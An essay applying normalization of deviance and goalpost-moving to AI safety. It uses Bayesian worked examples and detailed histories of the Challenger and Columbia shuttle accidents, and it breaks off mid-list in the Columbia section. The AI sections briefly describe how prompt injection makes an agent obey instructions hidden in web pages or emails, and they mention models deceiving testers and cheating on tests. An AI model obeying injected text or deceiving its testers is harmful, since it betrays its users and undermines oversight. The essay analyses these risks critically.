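# Normalization of Deviance and Goalpost-Moving as Obstacles to Updating on AI Risk Evidence

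## How warning signs can fail to change AI strategy

Normalization of deviance and goalpost-moving are two ways that warnings about a dangerous technology can lose their effect on the people in charge of it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the first term in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched after years of accepting damage to the seals in its booster rockets. Goalpost-moving is an everyday phrase for changing a test once somebody has passed it. Writers on AI safety now apply both terms to the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They worry that evidence of danger may keep coming in without changing the plans of these companies or the governments that oversee them.

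Evidence about AI risk mostly arrives in small pieces, each of which leaves room for doubt. For example, a model deceives its testers in a laboratory experiment, a safety researcher resigns, or an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser) does something its user did not ask for. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Transformer reported the computer scientist's view that a number of concerns had been purely theoretical until that year, when some models began to show early signs of deception and cheating.

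AI strategy changes in large steps. A company releases a model or holds it back, and a legislature passes a law or does not. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the EA Forum discussion site, argues that institutions need a single jolting event to change course, and gives the Soviet launch of Sputnik as an example. Many people in AI safety hope for something similar from a "warning shot", an AI incident of limited harm that shows how a much worse one could happen. If the evidence comes only as a long series of minor findings, there may never be a point when changing course seems necessary.

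### Four terms

Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as normal because earlier departures ended without disaster. Suppose a company requires an engineer to read and approve every command before an AI agent runs it on the company's servers. Busy engineers start approving commands without reading them. Nothing breaks, and a year later this is normal practice.

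Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, stressed that each decision in such a series looks correct and unremarkable to the people making it, and that only in hindsight can they see that all the decisions pointed one way. She also found that the NASA managers she studied followed every launch rule, a point that popular accounts tend to lose. The definition that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, for example, describes people who far exceed their own safety rules. At NASA, the deviance was in the hardware, which did not perform as the engineers had predicted, and the managers and engineers who accepted it were following their workplace's procedures. So a company could comply with every line of its safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, and still drift into treating warning signs as normal.

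Vaughan's account also explains how competent people come to discount a warning. Signals are mixed when trouble appears, somebody applies a fix, and several clean results follow. They are weak when they are hard to interpret or seem unlikely to recur. Signals that appear constantly become routine, and people start to treat them as proof that they understand the system. An AI developer could see all three kinds. The signal would be mixed if one version of a model cheated on its tests and the next behaved well, and routine if every model cheated a little.

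Goalpost-moving means changing a test or threshold once a system has met or nearly met it, so that the original consequence of meeting it no longer applies. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards for any model that can find a serious, previously unknown software flaw. When a model finds one, the developer might raise the threshold to ten flaws, despite having learned nothing new about how much harm one flaw can do, and release the model under the old safeguards.

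Revising a test or threshold is legitimate when new information shows that it measured the wrong thing or was set at the wrong level. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers used to track how well models write software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved and judged 59.4% of them materially flawed, mostly because the automatic checks rejected correct answers or required features that the problem description never mentioned. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, evidently from training. The audit covered only problems that were hard for models, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole set. Even so, OpenAI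 published reasons that outsiders could check and recommended a replacement, and the research group Epoch AI also labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

It is often hard to tell a legitimate revision from a moved goalpost. *Summits and Goalposts* (2026), an essay on AI progress, borrows a criterion from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, by which a change of test is respectable if it leads to new predictions and suspect if it only protects a conclusion its author already held. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding corrections that fitted past observations but predicted nothing new. The criterion works well for arguments about whether machines are intelligent, but less well for safety thresholds, which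 are promises to act as much as they are hypotheses. When a threshold changes, one also has to ask whether the new one still obliges anybody to act.

Motivated updating means changing one's beliefs more readily in response to welcome evidence than to unwelcome evidence. An executive might accept a reassuring test result immediately but ask for a troubling one of equal quality to be replicated. A campaigner might repeat every alarming anecdote and look for flaws only in reassuring studies. Normalization of deviance can happen without this bias, because people can gradually come to accept warning signs as normal while sincerely trying to interpret each one correctly.

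### What it costs to dismiss small signals

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a line of AI systems is seriously dangerous. Over the next two years, ten independent signals arrive, each 1.3 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each signal multiplies the odds of danger by 1.3. The official's starting odds are 1 to 9, so the first signal should raise the 10% belief to 12.6%, and five signals should raise it to 29%. All ten multiply the odds by about 13.8 (1.3 to the tenth power), which should raise the belief to 60.5%.

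Suppose a colleague considers each signal alone and decides that a move from 10% to 12.6% is too small to bother with. The colleague then judges the next signal starting from 10% again. After ten signals the colleague is still at 10%, even though no single judgment was badly wrong.

*Update Yourself Incrementally* (Yudkowsky, 2007) recommends shifting a belief a little with each small piece of evidence, in whichever direction the evidence points. *One Argument Against An Army* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a habit that prevents this. In its example, the fictional country Freedonia has three reasons to blame its neighbour for a series of meteor strikes. Each time somebody offers a reason for doubt, the Freedonians repeat their three reasons, conclude that they have won by three to one, and become more confident. Their mistake is that they count the same three reasons again each time they hear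 a new objection, but count each objection only once.

Some evidence suggests that incremental updating works in practice. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied more than 400,000 probability forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions over four years. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones made rare, large changes or restated their first answer. The frequent updaters also tended to know more about the subject and to be more open-minded, which may partly explain their accuracy.

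The 60% figure depends on its assumptions, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over those assumptions. If all ten signals are press reports of one experiment, they count as one signal, and the belief should stop at 12.6%. If each signal is only 1.1 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, ten of them raise the belief to 22%. At 1.05 times, they raise it to 15%. Months without a signal should lower the belief. Suppose that in any month a signal has a 65% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it is not, which gives the same ratio of 1.3. A month without a signal then multiplies the odds by 0.7, so ten months with signals and five without leave the belief at about 20%.

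An unchanged strategy is only weak evidence that a company is ignoring warning signs. Suppose the official will act only when belief passes 50%. After eight signals, an official who updates perfectly is at 47.5% and has done nothing, just like the colleague who ignored all eight. The two behave differently only after the ninth signal, which takes the first official to 54%. To tell them apart before then, an outside observer needs their stated probabilities or an earlier commitment about what would trigger action.

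Bayes' rule also limits how much more worried anyone should expect to become. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked through this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), after noticing that people grew more worried each time a better model came out. A belief should equal the average of the beliefs one expects to hold in future, so someone who puts the risk at 10% should see at most a one-in-six chance of ever putting it at 60%. Anyone who thinks the next few models will probably worry them more should already be more worried. Carlsmith allowed that steadily rising worry can be reasonable in some cases, for instance when the danger depends on a likely but uncertain event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and new evidence shows that event getting closer.

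### Who has applied the idea to AI

In a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI agents. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to make an AI agent that reads it obey them. No developer can guarantee that a model will resist this, but Rehberger observed that vendors and their customers still let agents take consequential actions based on such text. Because most runs go well, people gradually become less careful or drop human oversight altogether. He wrote that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) discussed the argument in a post with the same title and asked whether anybody would care about the problem before an attack caused headline-grabbing economic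 harm.

An uneventful run is only weak evidence of safety. A thousand runs without a failure make a failure rate above roughly 0.3% implausible, but at a rate just under that, an operator with a million runs a day would still have nearly 3,000 failures daily. The estimate also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make them different.

Rehberger wrote about people who sell and use AI agents. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote about AI developers. They took four mechanisms from the literature on organizational failure, illustrated them with past accidents, and then looked for them at AI companies.

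The first is production pressure, in which schedules, budgets and competition limit the time and money spent on safety. When Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing chose to modify its old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and a chain of compromises followed. Barkett and colleagues argue that such pressure gradually reverses the burden of proof, until those who want to stop must show that proceeding is unsafe. They assert that this has already happened in AI, but their support is thin. The works they cite include a 2014 book and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, both older than the release decisions in question.

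Barkett and colleagues call the second mechanism false assurance from prior success. A company's model passes the company's own evaluations, is released, and causes no catastrophe, and the company takes this as confirmation that the model is safe and the evaluations work. If an accident should raise one's estimate of the danger, the absence of an accident should lower it somewhat, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling the inference logically invalid. The mistake is to lower the estimate too much, and above all to extend the reassurance to a new, more capable model that nobody has tried yet.

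Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explained that senior reviewers at NASA depended on project teams for their analysis, so a team's optimistic reading was passed up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next review. Barkett and colleagues find the same pattern in the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had long handled small faults informally, without systematic reports. At AI companies, they point to the separation of safety teams from product teams and to safety researchers who publicly resigned, saying products came first.

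The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on the US aviation regulator's behalf, and a congressional investigation found that the regulator's managers had overruled their own engineers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Barkett and colleagues consider this perhaps the furthest advanced mechanism in AI, because developers write, run and enforce the evaluations meant to restrain them, and the expertise to check their work accumulates inside the same companies.

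### Three readings of the same facts

Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is not conclusive. Resignations, rewritten safety policies and models that pass tests yet misbehave are what one would expect if standards were drifting, but also if organizations were learning, under difficult conditions, to manage a technology that nobody fully understands. A company that raises a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards, may be doing so to permit its next release, or because it discovered that the old level was a guess and too low. People inside the company may also be unable to tell which is happening.

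A third reading is that the alarm was exaggerated and a calm response is correct. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", hold a version of this view. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique from AI Futures Project, quotes their argument that strong safety-related limits already slow the use of AI wherever the stakes are high, often through regulation such as US supervision of medical devices. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Their argument is most persuasive for regulated uses like medicine. It applies less to a developer's decision to train or release a general-purpose model, which no medical regulator reviews.

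Another writer, whom Willison quoted on his weblog, complained that predictions of human extinction always rest on "hand-wavy extrapolation" and placed the burden of proof on those who make them. Barkett and colleagues place it on those who want to proceed. The two demands are compatible, since one can ask a forecaster of extinction for a detailed mechanism and also ask a company for positive evidence that its next model is safe.

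In the worked example, this third reading means the signals are nearly as likely without the danger as with it, so ten of them should barely change anyone's mind. Testing it means checking whether the predicted harms have begun to occur. For the other two readings, Barkett and colleagues propose looking at many policy revisions over time. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If standards are drifting, changes should follow competitive events, and the language should become more permissive. But a rival's powerful new model is both a competitive event and new safety information, so dates alone will not always distinguish learning from drift. The reasons a company gave at the time, and whether it had safety findings to support them, will often be more informative.

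## The Challenger inquiry: how O-ring damage became acceptable

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. Its investigators traced the accident to a leaking joint in the right-hand booster rocket. They also collected nearly a decade of memos, test reports and briefing charts about that joint, which show, launch by launch, how engineers and managers came to accept damage that the design did not allow.

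### The joint and its seals

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of four steel segments packed with solid fuel. A tongue on the rim of one segment fitted into a groove on the rim of the next, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside. The secondary ring was a backup for the primary, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. A similar pair of rings sealed the joint between each booster and its exhaust nozzle.

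Hot gas that got through the putty could form a narrow jet and burn away part of a ring that had already sealed, which engineers called erosion. It could also escape past a ring that had not yet sealed and leave soot on the far side, which they called blow-by. Blow-by was more dangerous because the gas stripped away rubber much faster and did so before the ring had closed the gap.

The design allowed for neither. Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised the work, expected no hot gas to touch the rings, so any erosion, however shallow, departed from the standard.

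Some Marshall engineers doubted the joint before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the two halves of the joint apart by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol had calculated that it would press them together. Leon Ray of Marshall recommended a redesign and later drafted memos warning that the secondary ring could lose contact. NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims, and in 1980 classified the joint as having a working backup.

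Marshall withdrew that classification in December 1982, so the joint now violated a shuttle rule that such systems must survive a single failure. NASA headquarters waived the rule for the joint in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two managers told the Rogers Commission that NASA did this to let the flight go ahead, though the official who signed the waiver denied it.

### The damage, flight by flight

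After a launch, ships recovered the boosters from the sea and engineers took the joints apart. Before the next launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a ladder of meetings that began with the contractors, passed through Marshall and ended at headquarters. An appendix by the Rogers Commission sets the damage from each flight beside what managers told the reviews that followed. These are the main cases:

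| Flight | What engineers found | What managers told later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Primary ring in a booster joint eroded by 0.053 inches | Nothing at the next review |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion of 0.040 inches in a booster joint and 0.039 in a nozzle joint | Erosion is "acceptable" |
| 12th, August 1984 | Erosion of up to 0.046 inches, and the first soot past a primary ring | Erosion is "allowable" |
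| 15th, January 1985, the coldest so far at 53°F | Blow-by in four joints, erosion in two, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | An "acceptable risk" |
| 17th, April 1985 | Primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches without ever sealing; secondary ring eroded by 0.032 | Problem "closed" |
| 22nd, October 1985 | Erosion of 0.075 inches in a nozzle joint, and blow-by in two booster joints | "Within previously accepted experience" |
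| 24th, January 1986 | Erosion in a booster joint and a nozzle joint, and blow-by in another nozzle joint | No anomalies (the briefing came before the inspection) |

Before Challenger, managers accepted a widening range of O-ring damage, while the deepest erosion in any field joint remained the 0.053 inches found in 1981. They first accepted erosion of the primary ring, then soot behind it and heat on the secondary ring, and finally, in a nozzle joint, a primary ring that had never sealed and a secondary ring that had begun to burn.

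Calculations and tests supported each decision to accept O-ring damage. In March 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. Thiokol later lowered its estimate of the maximum to 0.070 inches, and in another test a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing, so the joint appeared to be getting safer. When engineers later opened the nozzle joint from the 17th flight, they found that a ring had lost 0.171 inches.

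Marshall blamed a leak check whose pressure was too low to reveal a bad ring, and said a higher pressure would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why the failed prediction for the nozzle joint had not made anyone doubt the same kind of prediction for the booster joints.

The leak check was one cause of erosion. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held, and the air blew holes in the putty that hot gas could later jet through. As Marshall raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at both organizations knew this and preferred some erosion to the risk of flying with a ring that did not seal. That may have been the right choice, but it also gave them a familiar explanation whenever damage appeared.

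### Five steps, repeated

Vaughan spent about nine years reconstructing these decisions for her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that the same five steps recurred from launch to launch. The tenth flight shows how they worked:

1. A signal of danger appears. Engineers found two charred rings.
2. Officials acknowledge it. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall put the erosion on the agenda as a "technical issue".
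3. Engineers review the evidence. They compared the predicted 0.090 inches with the 0.095 that a ring had survived.
4. Officials accept the risk. In late March 1984 headquarters agreed to fly "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement".
5. The shuttle flies. The 11th flight took off on 6 April and came back safely, with another eroded ring.

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains that the first decision to accept erosion set a numerical standard, and a successful flight turned that standard into a precedent. From then on, engineers asked whether new damage was within the limits they had already accepted. They stopped asking why gas was reaching the rings at all, or at least stopped delaying launches to find out.

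The briefing charts show how earlier decisions were used to justify later ones. After the cold 15th flight, Thiokol prepared a long analysis noting that low temperature made blow-by more likely. By the time it reached headquarters, Marshall had cut it to a single page that left out temperature. On that page, Marshall called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review held before the 11th flight. The redundancy was the backup seal that NASA had formally stopped counting on two years earlier. By late 1985, the usual entry on the charts was "within experience base".

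Some of this was genuine learning. The tests gave new information about how much damage a ring could survive, and a standard of no erosion may have been stricter than safety required. But no test could show how much damage the next flight would do. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman pointed out that the formula officials used to predict erosion did not closely fit its own data, and some points lay at twice the predicted value. If the 0.090-inch maximum was that uncertain, a 5% margin was worthless. He also objected to officials' claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the point of failure. He wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because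 the design has already failed.

In July 1985, after the discovery on the 17th flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle. He then waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger. In December, Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed, and Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a letter proposing to close the O-ring problem, although no repair existed. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later said was a clerical error.

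Feynman found similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. NASA had originally wanted sample engines to run without failure for twice the certified time. It later certified a set of turbine blades for 1,375 seconds, although cracks had appeared in a test at exactly that point. It also stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but he thought the evidence was thin.

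He found no such drift in the flight software. A separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and NASA investigated the origin of every error the team found. Even there, managers had begun to suggest that so much testing was no longer necessary.

### The night before the launch

Thiokol's engineers had good reason to worry about cold. In early 1985 they had squeezed O-ring rubber between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint would at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. A booster joint had to seal in well under a second. On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning's launch.

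That evening 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida joined a telephone conference. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had warned his vice-president the previous July of "a catastrophe of the highest order", led the case for delay. He argued that cold would stiffen the rings and thicken the grease around them, so the primary ring would seal more slowly. By the time gas got past it, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. His main evidence from flight came from the 15th launch, after which he had seen jet-black grease behind a primary ring, along 110 degrees of the joint's circumference.

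Somebody replied that the 22nd flight had blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly said the soot had been much lighter then, but he could not quantify the danger when asked.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. That was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, so even the people who opposed the launch based their limit on what had already flown. That flight also had the worst blow-by in the booster joints.

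George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, asked for five minutes to confer in private.

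The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the photographs and sketches again and stopped when they realized nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Cal Wiggins, then overruled the engineers. They reasoned that the data on the effects of cold were inconclusive and that a ring could lose 0.125 inches of rubber and still seal. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. When Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anybody disagreed, nobody on the line spoke.

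Before an ordinary launch, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Lund told the Rogers Commission that before the Challenger launch "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the change until days afterwards. No engineer could have met that demand. Feynman remarked at the hearings that five of the joints held that day, so anyone who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong.

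Later that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the O-rings because he regarded them as a matter for his own level of management, which had already settled it.

### What the data could have shown

During the conference, managers compared launch temperatures only for the flights with damaged rings. Those temperatures ran from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, which is why the example of the 22nd flight was so effective. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in their booster joints, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. One of those 20 could not be inspected because its boosters sank. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 0.4% chance that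 the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, since the Commission drew the dividing line after seeing the results. Thiokol already had nearly all of the data in its files.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted models of ring damage to the 23 earlier flights. They estimated at least a 13% chance that a booster joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%. The estimate is rough, because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight and they made it knowing the outcome. Taken at face value, it gives Challenger perhaps a seven in eight chance of surviving. Had it survived, the "experience base" would have extended down to 31°F, and Thiokol's engineers would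 have found the next cold launch even harder to oppose.

Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. The best outside evidence was an official's count of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 per rocket was fairer for mature designs, but the shuttle had two boosters, which brings the figure per flight back to 1 in 25.

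If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss was 0.96^24, or about 38%. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 it was 79%, and at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 it was almost 100%. Twenty-four flights without a loss were therefore only about 1.27 times as likely if the managers were right as if the engineers were. Someone choosing between these two estimates who gave the managers' a 10% chance of being correct should have raised that to about 12%. To support 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed roughly 300,000 flights without a loss.

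Seven of the 23 flights inspected also had damage in a booster joint. Feynman argued that flights would not have kept coming close to failure if the danger had been as remote as the managers believed. He saw each near failure as a warning, while officials were reassured by the safe landing. Psychologists have since examined this difference in laboratory studies of near misses. NASA's managers defended their figure by saying that crewed flight relied on engineering judgment, not numerical probabilities. Feynman replied that their own engineers judged the risk to be far higher. Marshall's engineers estimated a main engine failure rate of 1 in 300, while their managers estimated 1 in 100,000.

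### Three explanations

The Rogers Commission called the launch decision flawed, chiefly because Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official above him, had not heard about the Thiokol engineers' objections or the six waivers. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Missing information plausibly explains the decision on the final night, but it does not explain the years before it. The Commission found that the history of O-ring damage presented to headquarters in August 1985 was detailed enough to require action before the next flight. At that briefing, Thiokol's presenters called the lack of a good backup seal the most critical problem, but they also said it was safe to keep flying, and NASA did.

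Vaughan began her research expecting to write about misconduct, but after working through an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Commissioners had taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts shocked them, but under NASA's procedures it appeared on the charts for every part of the shuttle. She also rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because the engineers' analyses had convinced them it was safe to fly. The people who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments that accepted erosion.

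Vaughan also showed that the Commission's witnesses were a skewed sample. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

Some of her corrections are weaker than others. She accused the Commission of misquoting Ray's 1977 memo as calling the design "unacceptable", when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes the phrase correctly, and a 1979 memo that Ray drafted called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The Commission also cited a written requirement that Marshall report launch constraints to Aldrich's level. Marshall had not done so, even if it followed most other rules.

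A harsher reading is that managers knew they were gambling and put the schedule first. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) treats the ethical failings as one cause of the accident as well as a lesson from it. Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's account for a related reason, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." The 1983 waiver, the remark about April and the silence towards Aldrich all lend the harsher reading some support.

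*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, sums up the Commission's verdict as managers having "known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The evidence that they should have known is overwhelming, but the evidence that they knew and went ahead anyway is much weaker. Hardy said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, and NASA had already delayed Challenger three times and the flight before it seven times.

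Vaughan's explanation fits the years from 1981 to 1985 best, because it accounts for the agreement between engineers and managers. It fits the night before the launch less well, because by then the engineers openly disagreed. But the testimony about the burden of proof suggests that even Lund, who changed his vote, did not see that the standard had shifted.

The explanations also call for different remedies. If the cause was poor communication or bad managers, new reporting rules and new people could fix it, and NASA introduced both after 1986. But it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after years of accepting damage from falling foam. This favours Vaughan's view that the cause lay in the organization, although NASA had never given its safety office the authority that the Commission recommended.

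## Columbia, and what accident inquiries can prove

Columbia broke apart over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning from orbit, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a block of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. NASA had known for more than twenty years that the tank shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how engineers and managers got used to the foam loss and finds striking parallels with Challenger. The report provides unusually rich evidence about NASA, but it is less clear how far that evidence supports general claims about organizations, because accident inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards.

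### How foam became a maintenance matter

The tank held liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen, and the foam kept ice from forming on it. Ice could have broken off at launch and hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. Ceramic tiles protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry, and a thumbnail could mark the most delicate ones. NASA therefore specified that the tank should shed practically no debris of any kind.

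On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that NASA replaced more than 300. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing Columbia to fly if they had expected that damage. Foam loss is visible in photographs from 65 of the 79 missions that NASA photographed well enough to check, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where struts joined the orbiter's nose to the tank. The first piece known to have broken off, in June 1983, measured 19 by 12 inches. NASA logged the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", a category that required the agency to fix a problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after technicians repaired the tiles, and the paperwork included nothing about correcting the cause of the foam loss. Engineers attributed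 a second loss, in 1990, to trapped gas and made small holes in the foam to vent it, but later tests cast doubt on that explanation.

The third loss, in June 1992, left the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed the case as an "accepted flight risk" and another as "not considered a flight or safety issue". These classifications contradict each other under NASA's own definitions, because an accepted risk is a real threat that managers have decided to tolerate. Nobody noticed two further losses, in October 1992 and 1994, until the Board asked NASA to review its photographs.

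Meanwhile, around 1990, officials began to describe foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992 NASA for the first time launched a shuttle before closing the foam anomaly from the previous flight. By 1993 NASA was calling the damage "in-family", or within past experience, in its paperwork, much as the booster charts had once described O-ring erosion. Engineers kept working on the foam. After unusually heavy damage in 1997 they tried fixes over nine flights, and managers then closed the problem because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". That level was roughly the same as before 1997, so the target had changed from no debris to the usual amount.

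### The October 2002 strike

On 7 October 2002 a piece of bipod foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off during the launch of Atlantis and gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. The group that studied launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. The programme's control board instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, after the next shuttle's planned launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's mission as well.

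Before the November flight, the manager of the tank project argued for launching on the grounds that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue, the ramp's design had not changed, and the chance of losing foam was the same as before. The design had changed, and the Board later put the chance of losing foam at about 10% per flight, so an unchanged chance was not reassuring. NASA's headquarters safety office had estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, but its calculation left out three known losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had never shed any.

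Columbia's loss of bipod foam was the seventh, and the six harmless losses before it could not have shown that the next one would be harmless. If one loss in ten were fatal, six in a row would still pass without disaster 53% of the time, and if one in three were fatal, about 9% of the time. NASA knew of only four of the six.

NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the argument, but those at the meeting agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk", and the launch went ahead. Linda Ham, who had not objected at the meeting, described the argument three months later as "lousy then and still is".

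The schedule probably contributed. A delay past early December would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. Headquarters also wanted to launch a station module by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in under 16 months. It had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told the Board there was no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was. The Board sided with the workforce, though it said only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" decisions about the foam.

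### Columbia's last mission

Foam hit Columbia's wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, and photo analysts spotted it the next day. Engineers quickly estimated the size and speed of the piece, and later analysis showed their estimates were nearly right. They used a formula called Crater to predict the damage. NASA's contractors had checked Crater only against projectiles of up to three cubic inches, and this piece was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tile itself. The engineers discounted the result because the formula had overestimated damage in small tests and did not account for a tougher layer at the base of each tile.

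A related formula, based on tests with ice, indicated that debris hitting the wing's carbon leading edge at more than 15 degrees would penetrate it. In one of the engineers' scenarios, the foam hit there at 21 degrees. They reasoned that it would not penetrate because foam was less dense than ice.

They also knew how uncertain this was, and wanted photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Three requests went up the hierarchy. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the damage team, wrote, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" On 22 January the Defense Department started preparing to take pictures, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, had asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for images, and they said no, but she did not ask the engineers analysing the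 strike.

The managers had several reasons for their lack of concern:

- Foam had never endangered a shuttle before, and many of them had attended the October meeting that accepted the risk.
- An engineer they trusted, Calvin Schomburg, told them to expect a few damaged tiles. He was an expert on tiles but not on the carbon leading edge.
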